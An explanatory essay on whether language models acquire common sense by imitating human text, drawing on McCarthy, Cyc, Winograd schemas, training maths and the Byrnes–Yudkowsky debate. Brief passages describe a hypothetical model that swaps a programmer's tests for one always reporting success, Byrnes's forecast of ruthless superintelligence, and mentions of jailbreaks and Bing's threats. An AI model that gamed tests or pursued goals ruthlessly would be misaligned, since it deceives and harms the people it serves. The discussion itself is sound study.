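# Imitation of human text as a source of common sense in language models

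## What is the argument, and why was common sense thought to be hard for machines?

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage of building one, developers train it only to predict what comes next in text written mostly by people. The finished assistants seem to know many things that nobody set out to teach them, for instance that a dropped glass will probably break, or that someone who asks for "a couple of restaurants nearby" wants a short list. Such everyday knowledge and judgement are called common sense, and for most of the history of artificial intelligence, researchers considered it one of the hardest things to give a machine.

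One explanation of how the models came by it is imitation. The argument consists of three claims:

1. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text.
2. That text shows how people act, and why.
3. Current models therefore display human-like common sense by default, without anyone having built it in.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. A model might learn nearly everything from human text and still miss whatever people never bother to write down. Or the text might contain everything needed, but later training might damage what the model learned from it. The conclusion could also be true for an unrelated reason, such as developers teaching assistants to behave sensibly after they had learned to imitate text.

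Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that today's language models get their impressive capabilities almost entirely from imitative learning. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) In imitative learning, a system learns to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation, with no reward for the outcome. Byrnes reasons that a system that picked its outputs at random would practically never accomplish anything difficult, so something has to explain why a capable system picks the right ones. He sees only one explanation besides imitative learning that works in practice. This is consequentialist search, in which the system chooses actions for the outcome it expects from them, whether or not people usually act that way.

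### The stages of training

Suppose a user asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes follows this request through the stages of training, using figures he calls somewhat made-up. Before training, the numbers inside the model are random, and the chance that it prints a correct proof is about 1 in 10^50.

The model then goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. That writing includes many proofs, and the chance that the model writes a correct one rises to 0.1 per cent. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow the user's request with a proof or with more exercises in the same style.

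Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a predictor of which answers people prefer. They then train the model to give answers that the predictor scores highly. In the example, RLHF brings the model's chance of success to 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass tests or a proof in a form that software can verify. After RLVR, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

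Imitative learning here means only pretraining. When the text is a proof, pretraining scores the model on how well it predicts the writer's next words, not on whether the theorem is true.

Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 tenfold improvements needed to go from hopeless to a 30 per cent success rate. Byrnes means "most" in this sense, although he puts the share at 99 per cent and his invented figures give about 95. A user who needs the proof would probably count differently, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is of little use to her, while one that succeeds three times in ten is useful. The claim about abilities therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on the success rates, which in this example are guesses.

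### What common sense includes

Common sense here means the everyday knowledge and judgement about things, people and intentions that most people share and rarely state. People agree on it less than this definition suggests. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, borrow a definition from the social sciences in which a person has common sense to the extent that their beliefs match those of their community and they know which beliefs the community holds. They collected judgements of 4,407 statements from 2,046 people, each of whom judged fifty. Nearly half of those who saw the saying that eighty per cent of success is showing up disagreed with it. "Human-like" common sense therefore covers a range, from beliefs that most people share to beliefs that many dispute.

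Four kinds of common sense matter for the argument, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave good examples of three of them. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he asked his audience to imagine him knocking a glass of water off the podium. Everyone knows from physical common sense that the glass will break within a fraction of a second and that the water will not splash even ten feet, and nobody works this out from the equations of fluid flow. Social common sense concerns what other people know, believe, want and intend. For example, a patient will not take a foul-tasting medicine unless someone has convinced him that he needs it. Moral common sense concerns what people owe one another, such as keeping a promise or leaving a stranger's diary shut. McCarthy does not list it, perhaps because he was discussing programs that advise doctors.

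McCarthy's example of common sense in reading instructions is an order for a bird cage. If the builder makes the cage without a top and the customer refuses to pay, a judge will side with the customer. If the builder adds a top and the customer objects that his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had mentioned that the bird could not fly. McCarthy concluded that, by convention, a speaker may leave the normal case unsaid but has to mention the exception. The topless cage is also a small example of a literal-genie failure, in which someone follows the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its obvious purpose.

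McCarthy distinguished common-sense knowledge from common-sense reasoning, though he admitted that the line between them was not fixed. For example, everyone knows that colliding objects often make a noise, and a person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude that the dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. The rule-based programs of his day held each fact only as part of one specific procedure and could not use it elsewhere.

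Knowing what is sensible does not necessarily dispose someone to do it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and what queueing leads to, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless he already likes ice cream or cares about fitting in. Byrnes also points out that hunters reason about the minds of the animals they are about to kill. A machine could similarly have excellent social knowledge and no inclination to be considerate. For example, it could explain that a programmer wants working software, and then replace her tests with a line that always reports success.

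A quiz on everyday facts would not reveal this. In theory, the imitation argument answers the difficulty, because a model that learns to reproduce the conduct itself should acquire the disposition along with the knowledge.

### Why it resisted programming

McCarthy had set out the problem a quarter of a century earlier in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report he and Minsky wrote at MIT. McCarthy observed that programs were starting to solve problems that demand high intelligence in people, yet none could manage verbal reasoning simple enough for practically anyone. He proposed a program called the advice taker. A user would tell it facts, written as sentences in formal logic, and the program would draw the obvious conclusions and carry out any that were commands. By his definition,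 a program has common sense if it deduces by itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of its existing knowledge and of whatever a user tells it.

McCarthy considered letting a machine find good behaviour by trial and error, but rejected the idea because useful behaviours are incredibly rare among all the possible ones, and because a small, sensible change in behaviour usually doesn't correspond to a simple change in the machine's code. Byrnes describes the same difficulty with his figure of 1 in 10^50. Pretraining avoids it by starting from a record of what people have already done, which was not an option in 1958. McCarthy's solution was to instruct the program, because he thought it had to be possible to tell a program something before the program could learn it.

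Telling machines what people know by common sense turned out to be the hard part. People often withdraw ordinary conclusions when they learn new facts, which standard logic does not allow. In an example from McCarthy's 1984 lecture, it makes sense to ask a friend for a lift because he owns a car. It no longer does if the car is at the garage, but it does again if the car will be ready in half an hour. Similarly, the rule that birds fly has exceptions for penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers, and the list has no natural end. McCarthy and others had devised logics that allow for exceptions, but he still reported that putting common-sense knowledge into formal terms had proved very difficult.

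MYCIN shows how a program without common sense could fail. It was an expert system (a program meant to embody a specialist's knowledge) that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But when a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics but none for illness or death, and McCarthy called such systems "brittle".

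The computer scientist Douglas Lenat concluded that somebody would have to write the missing knowledge down, and he began in 1984. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-entered axioms covering some hundred thousand concepts. The axioms state, for example, that a person has to be awake to eat, that one can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Even these hold only under assumptions (nobody sees noses in the dark, and surgeons see hearts), so Lenat's team had to attach each axiom to the contexts in which it was true.

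Lenat would have preferred a program that learned by reading, but he thought a program would need common sense to understand the text it was supposed to learn common sense from. The million axioms were supposed to give Cyc enough common sense to collect further knowledge with less help. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that forty years of work produced 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and judges that the system never reached maturity. That judgment is hard to check because of the secrecy of Lenat's company, though Liu also counts the lack of public evidence against Cyc.

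Lenat also wrote that facts of this kind are unlikely to appear in textbooks or encyclopedias, even those for children, because stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting. This bears directly on the imitation argument, because if a model learns from print and print leaves these facts out, the model ought to lack them.

### One sentence about a suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern turned the problem into a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. One sentence from their best-known pair is: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The test-taker must say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase.

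Grammatically, "it" could be either the trophy or the suitcase. To choose, a reader has to know that fitting in something means going inside it, so the suitcase is the container, and that a rigid object goes into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. The trophy could therefore fail to fit because it is too large or because the suitcase is too small. The word "because" introduces the cause of the failure. A big suitcase would only make packing easier, so "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the same knowledge leads to the suitcase.

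Other schemas require knowledge of people. In one, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. To work out who "they" are, the reader has to know what each group is likely to want and to worry about. The designers threw out sentences that word association could settle. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, for example, a program can resolve "they" just from how much more often "pregnant" appears near "women" than near "pills". For the sentences they kept, Levesque and colleagues thought that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much, since words such as "given" and "received" appear in such similar contexts. Lenat had used nearly the same sentence about demonstrators, and he also thought that word statistics could not resolve it.

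For some time the forecast looked sound. When the organisers ran the test as a contest, the best entry got 58 per cent right and nobody won a prize, according to their page on *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. As late as 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his obituary of Lenat that the work of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still had to be done. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that language models have made significant progress on such tests, and a base model learns almost entirely from a large body of text. If the imitation argument is right, Lenat and the designers of the schemas were either wrong about what text could teach or right only about the cruder statistical methods they had in mind.

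### Who makes the argument, and what for

Some people use the argument only as an explanation. They say an assistant talks like a person with a typical person's knowledge because it learned from what such people wrote. In Byrnes's version, human-like desires, habits and beliefs also "come along for the ride", because they lie behind the behaviour that the model reproduces.

Others use the argument for reassurance. Writers on AI safety in the 2010s worried a lot about literal-genie failures. According to Byrnes, many researchers who work on language models now treat that worry as almost a joke. They say that a model asked to help make paperclips will help in the normal human way, without wiping out humanity to make room for factories. Byrnes disagrees with these researchers and reports their view with some irritation, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he concedes that Claude's seeming "basically nice,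 by and large" is some evidence for feeling good about current models.

Byrnes means his argument as a warning. If today's models behave decently because they imitate people, they may not stay decent if they come to rely less on imitation. He expects that any system able to go far beyond human knowledge will have to run on consequentialist search, whether it grows out of language models or replaces them. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that this kind of search leads to ruthless behavior even when the aim sounds harmless. For example, a system built to make a person happy might drug him by force.

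The optimists and Byrnes agree on much about current models, and testing those models alone cannot show who is right. His forecast also assumes that imitation cannot get a system that far and that search will by default override the habits learned from people. A commenter on the essay doubted both assumptions. The commenter suggested that a good enough imitation of humans would include the human ability to invent new things, and that a system that started from human imitation might keep human-like goals even as it became better at pursuing them.

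## How does predicting human text become acting like a human?

In a language model, the step from predicting human text to acting like a human comes from how developers score the model during pretraining and how they run it afterwards. Byrnes and the optimists both assume that a model trained to predict what people write will act much as people do. This isn't obvious, since a chess player can foresee her opponent's blunder without making it herself.

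### The training objective

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. The loss is one bit if q is 50 per cent and 6.6 bits if q is 1 per cent. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss.

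Suppose that after "The soup was too hot, so she", people write "waited" 70 per cent of the time, "blew on it" 25 per cent and "drank it" 5 per cent. (Real writers would use far more than three continuations, and "blew on it" is more than one token, but the arithmetic works the same way.) Over many such passages, the model's average loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of writers who continue with x, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Four models with different probabilities would score as follows:

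| "waited" | "blew on it" | "drank it" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.01 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.30 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.08 |

The model that is almost certain of the most common choice does worse than the one that guesses blindly, because it incurs a large loss whenever a writer chooses something else.

No model can get its cross-entropy loss below 1.08 bits on this sentence. The loss is the sum of two terms, L = H(p) + D(p‖q). The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) measures how much the writers' continuations vary, and the model can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) is the extra loss from any mismatch between the model and the writers. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every continuation. For the blind guess, the divergence is about half a bit.

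A model therefore gets the lowest loss by reproducing what people wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote it. A model that always had the woman sensibly wait would have a higher loss, and so would one that left out the people who burn their tongues. The proportions reflect what people write about soup, which may differ from what they do with it.

### From a prediction to an action

After pretraining, developers can use the same model to produce text. Software draws one continuation at random, with the model's probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. At the optimum, the woman will wait in about 700 of every 1,000 stories, blow on her soup in 250 and drink it in 50. Human writers would produce the same mixture, so nobody could tell the two sets of stories apart by what she does. (If the software always takes the likeliest continuation,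 she waits every time, and the output matches the most common choice rather than the population.)

The mixture depends on the context. If an earlier sentence mentions that the woman has a train to catch, fewer writers will have her wait, so an accurate model will assign that continuation a lower probability. A description of the speaker also narrows the mixture, which matters for trained assistants.

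Some text, such as a reply to a customer or a command typed into a computer, is itself an action rather than a description of one. If a model has learned what programmers type when a test fails, and someone connects it to a machine that runs whatever it outputs, the machine will run the command that the model predicts a programmer would type next.

A model that predicts one token at a time can still look ahead. Someone who writes "She asked the waiter for an ice cube" probably has the ice cube in mind before writing "an", and a model predicts "an" better if it has already computed something about ice. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game, where thinking about later moves makes the prediction more accurate. It also points out that the model's calculations at one position feed into its calculations at later ones. Training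 therefore adjusts the earlier calculations to help predict later tokens as well.

### Behaviour cloning

Engineers have used the same method to control machines since the 1980s. They record an expert at work, for instance a driver's view of the road and her steering, train a program to predict what she did from what she saw, and then let the program steer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain that this is attractive because for many tasks, such as grasping an object, showing the right behaviour is simple, while writing a formula that rewards it is hard. McCarthy and Lenat had a similar difficulty with common sense, which people can display much more easily than they can write down.

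*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The text so far corresponds to a driver's view of the road, and the next token corresponds to the driver's turn of the wheel.

The comparison also points to a known weakness of imitation. Suppose the cloned driver drifts slightly towards the verge. The expert never drove there, so the program has no good examples of what to do, steers a little worse and drifts further. Under the standard analysis, if each step of a task is worth up to one point, the expected shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a trip can quadruple the expected shortfall. One remedy is to let the program drive while the expert says what she would have done at each moment.

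A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives a version of this argument that he credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In his example, a chatbot annotating a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't make such mistakes, so the text is now unlike anything in training. The model continues as if the false sentence were true, and its moves become nonsense. If this happens in general, a model could behave like a person for a page but not for a hundred pages.

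Foster and colleagues show that such drift is not inevitable. They proved that when a program is trained with the logarithmic loss from the soup example, the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. A simplified test on text generation gave largely the same result, though less clearly.

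The proof assumes that the program can match the expert exactly, and no language model can match everyone who has written on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* drops this assumption and finds that a learner could still avoid the growth of errors in principle, but that there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can reduce it. The soup calculation is therefore a good guide to single sentences and short replies, but a less certain one to long stretches of work.

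### Imitation without a wish to imitate

Byrnes thinks people underrate how strange this kind of learning is. In *Foom & Doom 2* he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. After training, the software generates text by sampling from the same probabilities that served as the model's predictions, without a separate step to decide whether to act on them.

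Human brains have no such shortcut, according to Byrnes. When someone predicts what a friend is about to say, she predicts sounds, but when she speaks, her brain sends commands to her larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do it because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

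The part of this contrast about language models just describes how the software works, but the part about brains is more open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that brains also learn largely by prediction. For example, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Byrnes can accept this, since a child who correctly expects "six" still has to choose whether to say it. But some theories of the brain, such as active inference, explain movement itself as a form of prediction. If they are right, the difference between brains and language models is smaller than Byrnes believes.

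As a result, a base model's imitation doesn't depend on admiration or approval. Unlike a detective, who can read a thousand fraudulent letters and remain honest, a base model that has learned from those letters will write another if the context calls for one.

Byrnes suggests that this kind of learning also explains why people call a model's invented book titles "hallucinations", although he says he doesn't know the word's history. A base model asked for a reference outputs what a reference there would probably look like, much as a person who hallucinates perceives what isn't there.

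### Why the result is more than copying

Most sentences longer than a few words occur only once. A program that only counted what followed each exact phrase would have no data on a new one, such as "The porridge was scalding, so the astronaut". A neural network uses the same internal numbers for soup, porridge, tea and bathwater, so adjusting them to predict a passage about one also changes its predictions about the others. It can therefore give sensible odds for what the astronaut does next, even if nobody has written about an astronaut with hot porridge. This is generalisation, and without it the imitation argument would apply only to situations that someone had already described in the same words.

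Many situations also call for several abilities at once. For example, a user might ask for a limerick in which the soup is too hot and the woman is eating at the home of her future mother-in-law. The model has to combine a fact about hot liquids with table manners and a verse form. There are far too many such combinations to learn separately. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 trillion different sets of five, and a fifty-word example of each would take some 400 trillion words.

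Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of how models might learn to combine skills. They start from the scaling laws, measured regularities in how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and its training text. They then use a statistical framework to link the loss to competence at the basic skills that language tasks require. In their analysis, models become competent at combinations of skills at almost the same scale as at the individual skills. They call this "slingshot generalization" because a naive reading of the usual theory of learning would lead one to expect much less.

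Arora and Goyal's theory gives a reason to expect that a model trained only to predict text will combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't establish that any particular combination will work. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) observes that the theory leaves open which skills are the building blocks and how they combine in practice, and cites Yu and colleagues (2024) for a direct test of whether models can combine language skills in new ways.

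There is also evidence that a lot of prediction is fairly shallow. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different points in pretraining. They tested how well three simple quantities explain the probability a model gives to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. Together these explained up to 98 per cent of the variance, even though the test sentences were not in the training data.

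The figure is an average over ordinary words, most of which are easy to predict from their neighbours. It is a serious objection to the idea that a model reasons carefully about every word. But deciding whether a trophy or a suitcase is too big depends on a rare kind of prediction where frequency and association help little, and a model could get all such cases right or all of them wrong with hardly any effect on the average. The largest of the models had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Michaelov and colleagues found that larger ones moved further from the crudest word statistics as training went on.

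Byrnes sees a different limit to generalisation. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the commenter who doubted his forecast also argued that a model which can't go on learning as people do is a poor imitation of a person, so the failure reflects a flaw in today's models rather than a limit of imitation. Byrnes replied by imagining a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He expects the model to learn category theory, along with beginners' misconceptions, but he doesn't think it would learn how to learn in a way that carried over to a subject missing from its training text.

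### Predictor or imitator?

Yudkowsky thinks "imitator" is the wrong word for these models because, as he points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, predicting what a person writes can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for large enough primes. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section after running the experiment, while the model has to predict the results without running it.

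Yudkowsky also uses the example of human error. A person can make a mistake without foreseeing it, but a perfect predictor would have to know her well enough to say which mistake comes next. He compares the predictor to an actress playing her, who reproduces the errors without being error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting internet text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it ended up thinking as humans do.

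Yudkowsky's argument is partly right. When other readers challenged him, he explained that he was answering people who claim that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. The loss formula sets no such limit. A model reaches the minimum loss on the soup by matching ordinary people, while on the list of primes it can do so only by doing something no person can do. But a training objective that allows superhuman prediction doesn't guarantee that any model will achieve it. One sceptical commenter complained that nobody had given a reason to think that existing designs, at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of text, could ever predict that well.

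Yudkowsky's conclusion about how models think is much weaker. A reviewer of the essay objected that it shows only that the training task is prediction, then asserts that the model is a predictor. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference between what a system was trained to do and how it thinks with the example of evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, even though someone doing a sum is not thinking about either. Another critic noted that brains also partly work by predicting what the senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would be just as impossibly hard. The difficulty of perfect prediction therefore can't show that a system doesn't think like a human, because the same reasoning would apply to humans.

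A model with limited capacity may predict text best by taking the same steps as the writer. Young children often write "goed" for "went", and a model can predict this with little capacity by applying the same rule as the child. But predicting exactly when a typist's finger will slip would take near-total knowledge of the typist, so a limited model does better to give every typo a small probability and use its capacity elsewhere. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which method it uses for which kind of text.

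Researchers who look inside a model sometimes find very unfamiliar machinery. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes research at Anthropic, which develops Claude, into how the model predicts where a line of text will break. A person at a typewriter watches the margin, whereas Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters in the line as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares them by a kind of rotation. The line breaks still come out where a person would put them. Yudkowsky could fairly cite this as human-like output from an alien process. However, the essay adds that the brain cells that track a person's location seem to use about equally odd geometry, so strangeness at this level doesn't show that the thinking is inhuman.

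In a note to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes replies to the actress comparison by arguing that Yudkowsky is thinking of prediction as humans do it, where a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it. An actress has her own aims and chooses to play the part, but a model in pretraining makes no such choice because its prediction is already its behaviour. This removes the main reason to assume that an agent with other plans is producing the text. It doesn't prove that a network contains no such agent, because a network may compute a great deal that doesn't show in its output. Byrnes also accepts that trained models differ from people in other ways.

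Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for both the trained network and the text it generates. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls these models simulators. janus compares the trained network to a law of physics, and the text produced by repeated sampling to the events that unfold under that law. On this view, it is consistent to say that the network predicts and that the woman in the story waits for her soup.

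The loss formula supports Byrnes on behaviour. The loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives, so a model close to the minimum will act like the writers in the situations that the training text covers. But two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss whatever goes on inside them, so the formula can't show that the model reaches its answers as a person would. This matters in unfamiliar situations, where two networks that agreed on all the training text may behave differently. Byrnes mentions two cases in which models did not generalise as a human would: jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users.

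## How much of human life can be learned from text?

A model that predicts text well will act like the writers only in the kinds of situation that the text covers, so the imitation argument depends on what people write down. Much of this writing is about action. A forum thread about a leaking tap usually starts with someone who wants to fix it, covers what they have tried and what strangers advise, and sometimes ends with a report on whether the advice worked. Recipes put steps in order, and novels describe motives that an onlooker couldn't see.

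Writing is also an action. The person with the tap wants help, the stranger who replies may want to help or to show off, and both choose their words to suit. If a model could work out from the words what each writer wanted, it would have learned something about people that neither stated.

### Inferring the writer

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes make this kind of inference, because it helps them to predict text. He starts from a standard account of action in which a person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention from them, and then acts. When the action is a piece of writing, the account has three steps:

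1. (B, D) ~ p(B, D)
2. I ~ p(I | B, D)
3. U ~ p(U | I)

A language model in training sees only a writer's words, not the beliefs, desires and intention behind them. But beliefs and desires influence the words, so a model that can estimate them from the start of a document will predict the rest better. For example, suppose a text begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model has to work out what else such a writer would believe rather than rely on what most people think.

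Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors (type A) believed one set of statements, a third (type B) believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article consisted of ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, without any information about who wrote each one. When the network wrote new articles, 31 per cent were consistent with type A, 33 per cent with type B, and the other 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. By the fifth token, Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for type A, the network produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

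The encyclopedia contradicts itself, as the internet does, but the network could still write as one consistent author. Andreas describes similar evidence from models, now old, that learned from real text. Li and colleagues (2021) located a model's internal record of whether a beaker in a set of laboratory instructions was full. After they changed the record to "empty", the model never gave an instruction to pour the beaker out. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed any answers.

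These results suggest that models learn to connect who is writing with what that person would say. But "Professor Smith" still got 42 per cent of the questions wrong, and Andreas says that the experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and desire. A model also can't infer a fact that has left no trace in the text, and people leave many facts out of what they write.

### What people don't bother to write

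Lenat expected print to lack the most basic facts because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured the gap between how often something is true or happens and how often people write it down, which they call reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States, motorcycles crashed some 650 times as often as planes, but plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

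Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. People tell each other what the listener doesn't already know, so they mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, the usual color. They also write about what they care about, so someone reporting on a forest fire will count the burnt houses but probably not the chipmunks killed. Some knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can grab something out of reach, hardly ever gets into print because people acquire it before they can talk.

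The usual example is the phrase "black sheep", which outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, according to the blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016). A program that estimated the colour of sheep by counting phrases would therefore classify nearly all of them as black.

A language model learns to match the proportions in which people write things, and those proportions depend on the context. Overall, they are badly wrong about the color of sheep, which seems to make the problem worse. Writers often put "black" in front of "sheep" because of the idiom, but few of them would finish the sentence "most sheep are" with "black". A reader of the blog post searched the web and got 64 hits for "most sheep are white" and two for "most sheep are black", neither of which claimed that most sheep are black. An accurate predictor could therefore write about the black sheep of the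 family and still correctly answer what color most sheep are.

People also reveal common sense without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme point out that someone who complains that both legs hurt assumes that people have two legs. Similarly, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is worth writing only because dropped glasses often break, so a reader could learn this fact, McCarthy's example of physical common sense, from a sentence about an exception.

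Early models made little use of such clues. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) compared the colours that models assigned to objects with human judgements and with counts of phrases in text. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched the human judgements. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour, whose colour writers have the least reason to mention.

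Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models. They used the same 521 objects and asked each model to complete a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", with eleven colours to choose from. (In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana".) The results were as follows, with five worked examples in the prompt for the two large models:

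| Method | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting phrases in books | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 63% | 82% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 65% | 81% |

As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to human judgements and slightly further from the phrase counts, so the large models had learned something that those counts don't capture. Liu and colleagues admit that they counted only phrases of two or three words, so the models may have memorised longer passages that state the usual colour. Memorisation would make the result less impressive as reasoning, but the models would still have learned common sense from text.

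Some reporting bias remains. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black. But when GPT-4 only had to choose the more plausible of two options, it was right about 95 per cent of the time for colours in Paik's dataset and about 89 per cent for shapes and materials in another. For simple properties of familiar things, reporting bias now seems to cause particular errors rather than prevent models from learning.

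### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than missing facts. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language. In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it finds patterns so well that it learns to predict the islanders' replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and it can't work out a reply from the earlier conversations.

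Part of this argument is a prediction that such a system will fail in new situations. The octopus learns from a small and rather odd sample of language, since it hears only two people, while a language model is also trained on survival guides, accident reports and advice from carpenters. A better test of the prediction is to ask a model about combinations of things that its training text is unlikely to mention.

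*On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (Collier, Liu and Shareghi, 2022) compared several versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT with 61 people on 320 yes-or-no questions about sixteen relations between things, such as whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil, whether someone can drive a helmet, and whether a wool fibre can contain a credit card. The researchers dropped any question they could find on the web in nearly the same words. The three smallest models fell outside the human range. One of the largest was within it for half the relations, but was at the bottom of the range or below it on questions about parts and wholes or what people can do with an object. ChatGPT did far better on the qualities of objects but remained weak on several part-and-whole relations.

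The octopus in the story fails completely, whereas these models got a lot right, and larger ones did better. Their mistakes are roughly where Bender and Koller would expect, on questions that a person might answer by picturing an object or remembering how it feels to hold. But some spatial knowledge can be learned from text. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed that text-only models can generalise ideas such as left and right well enough to reason about navigation.

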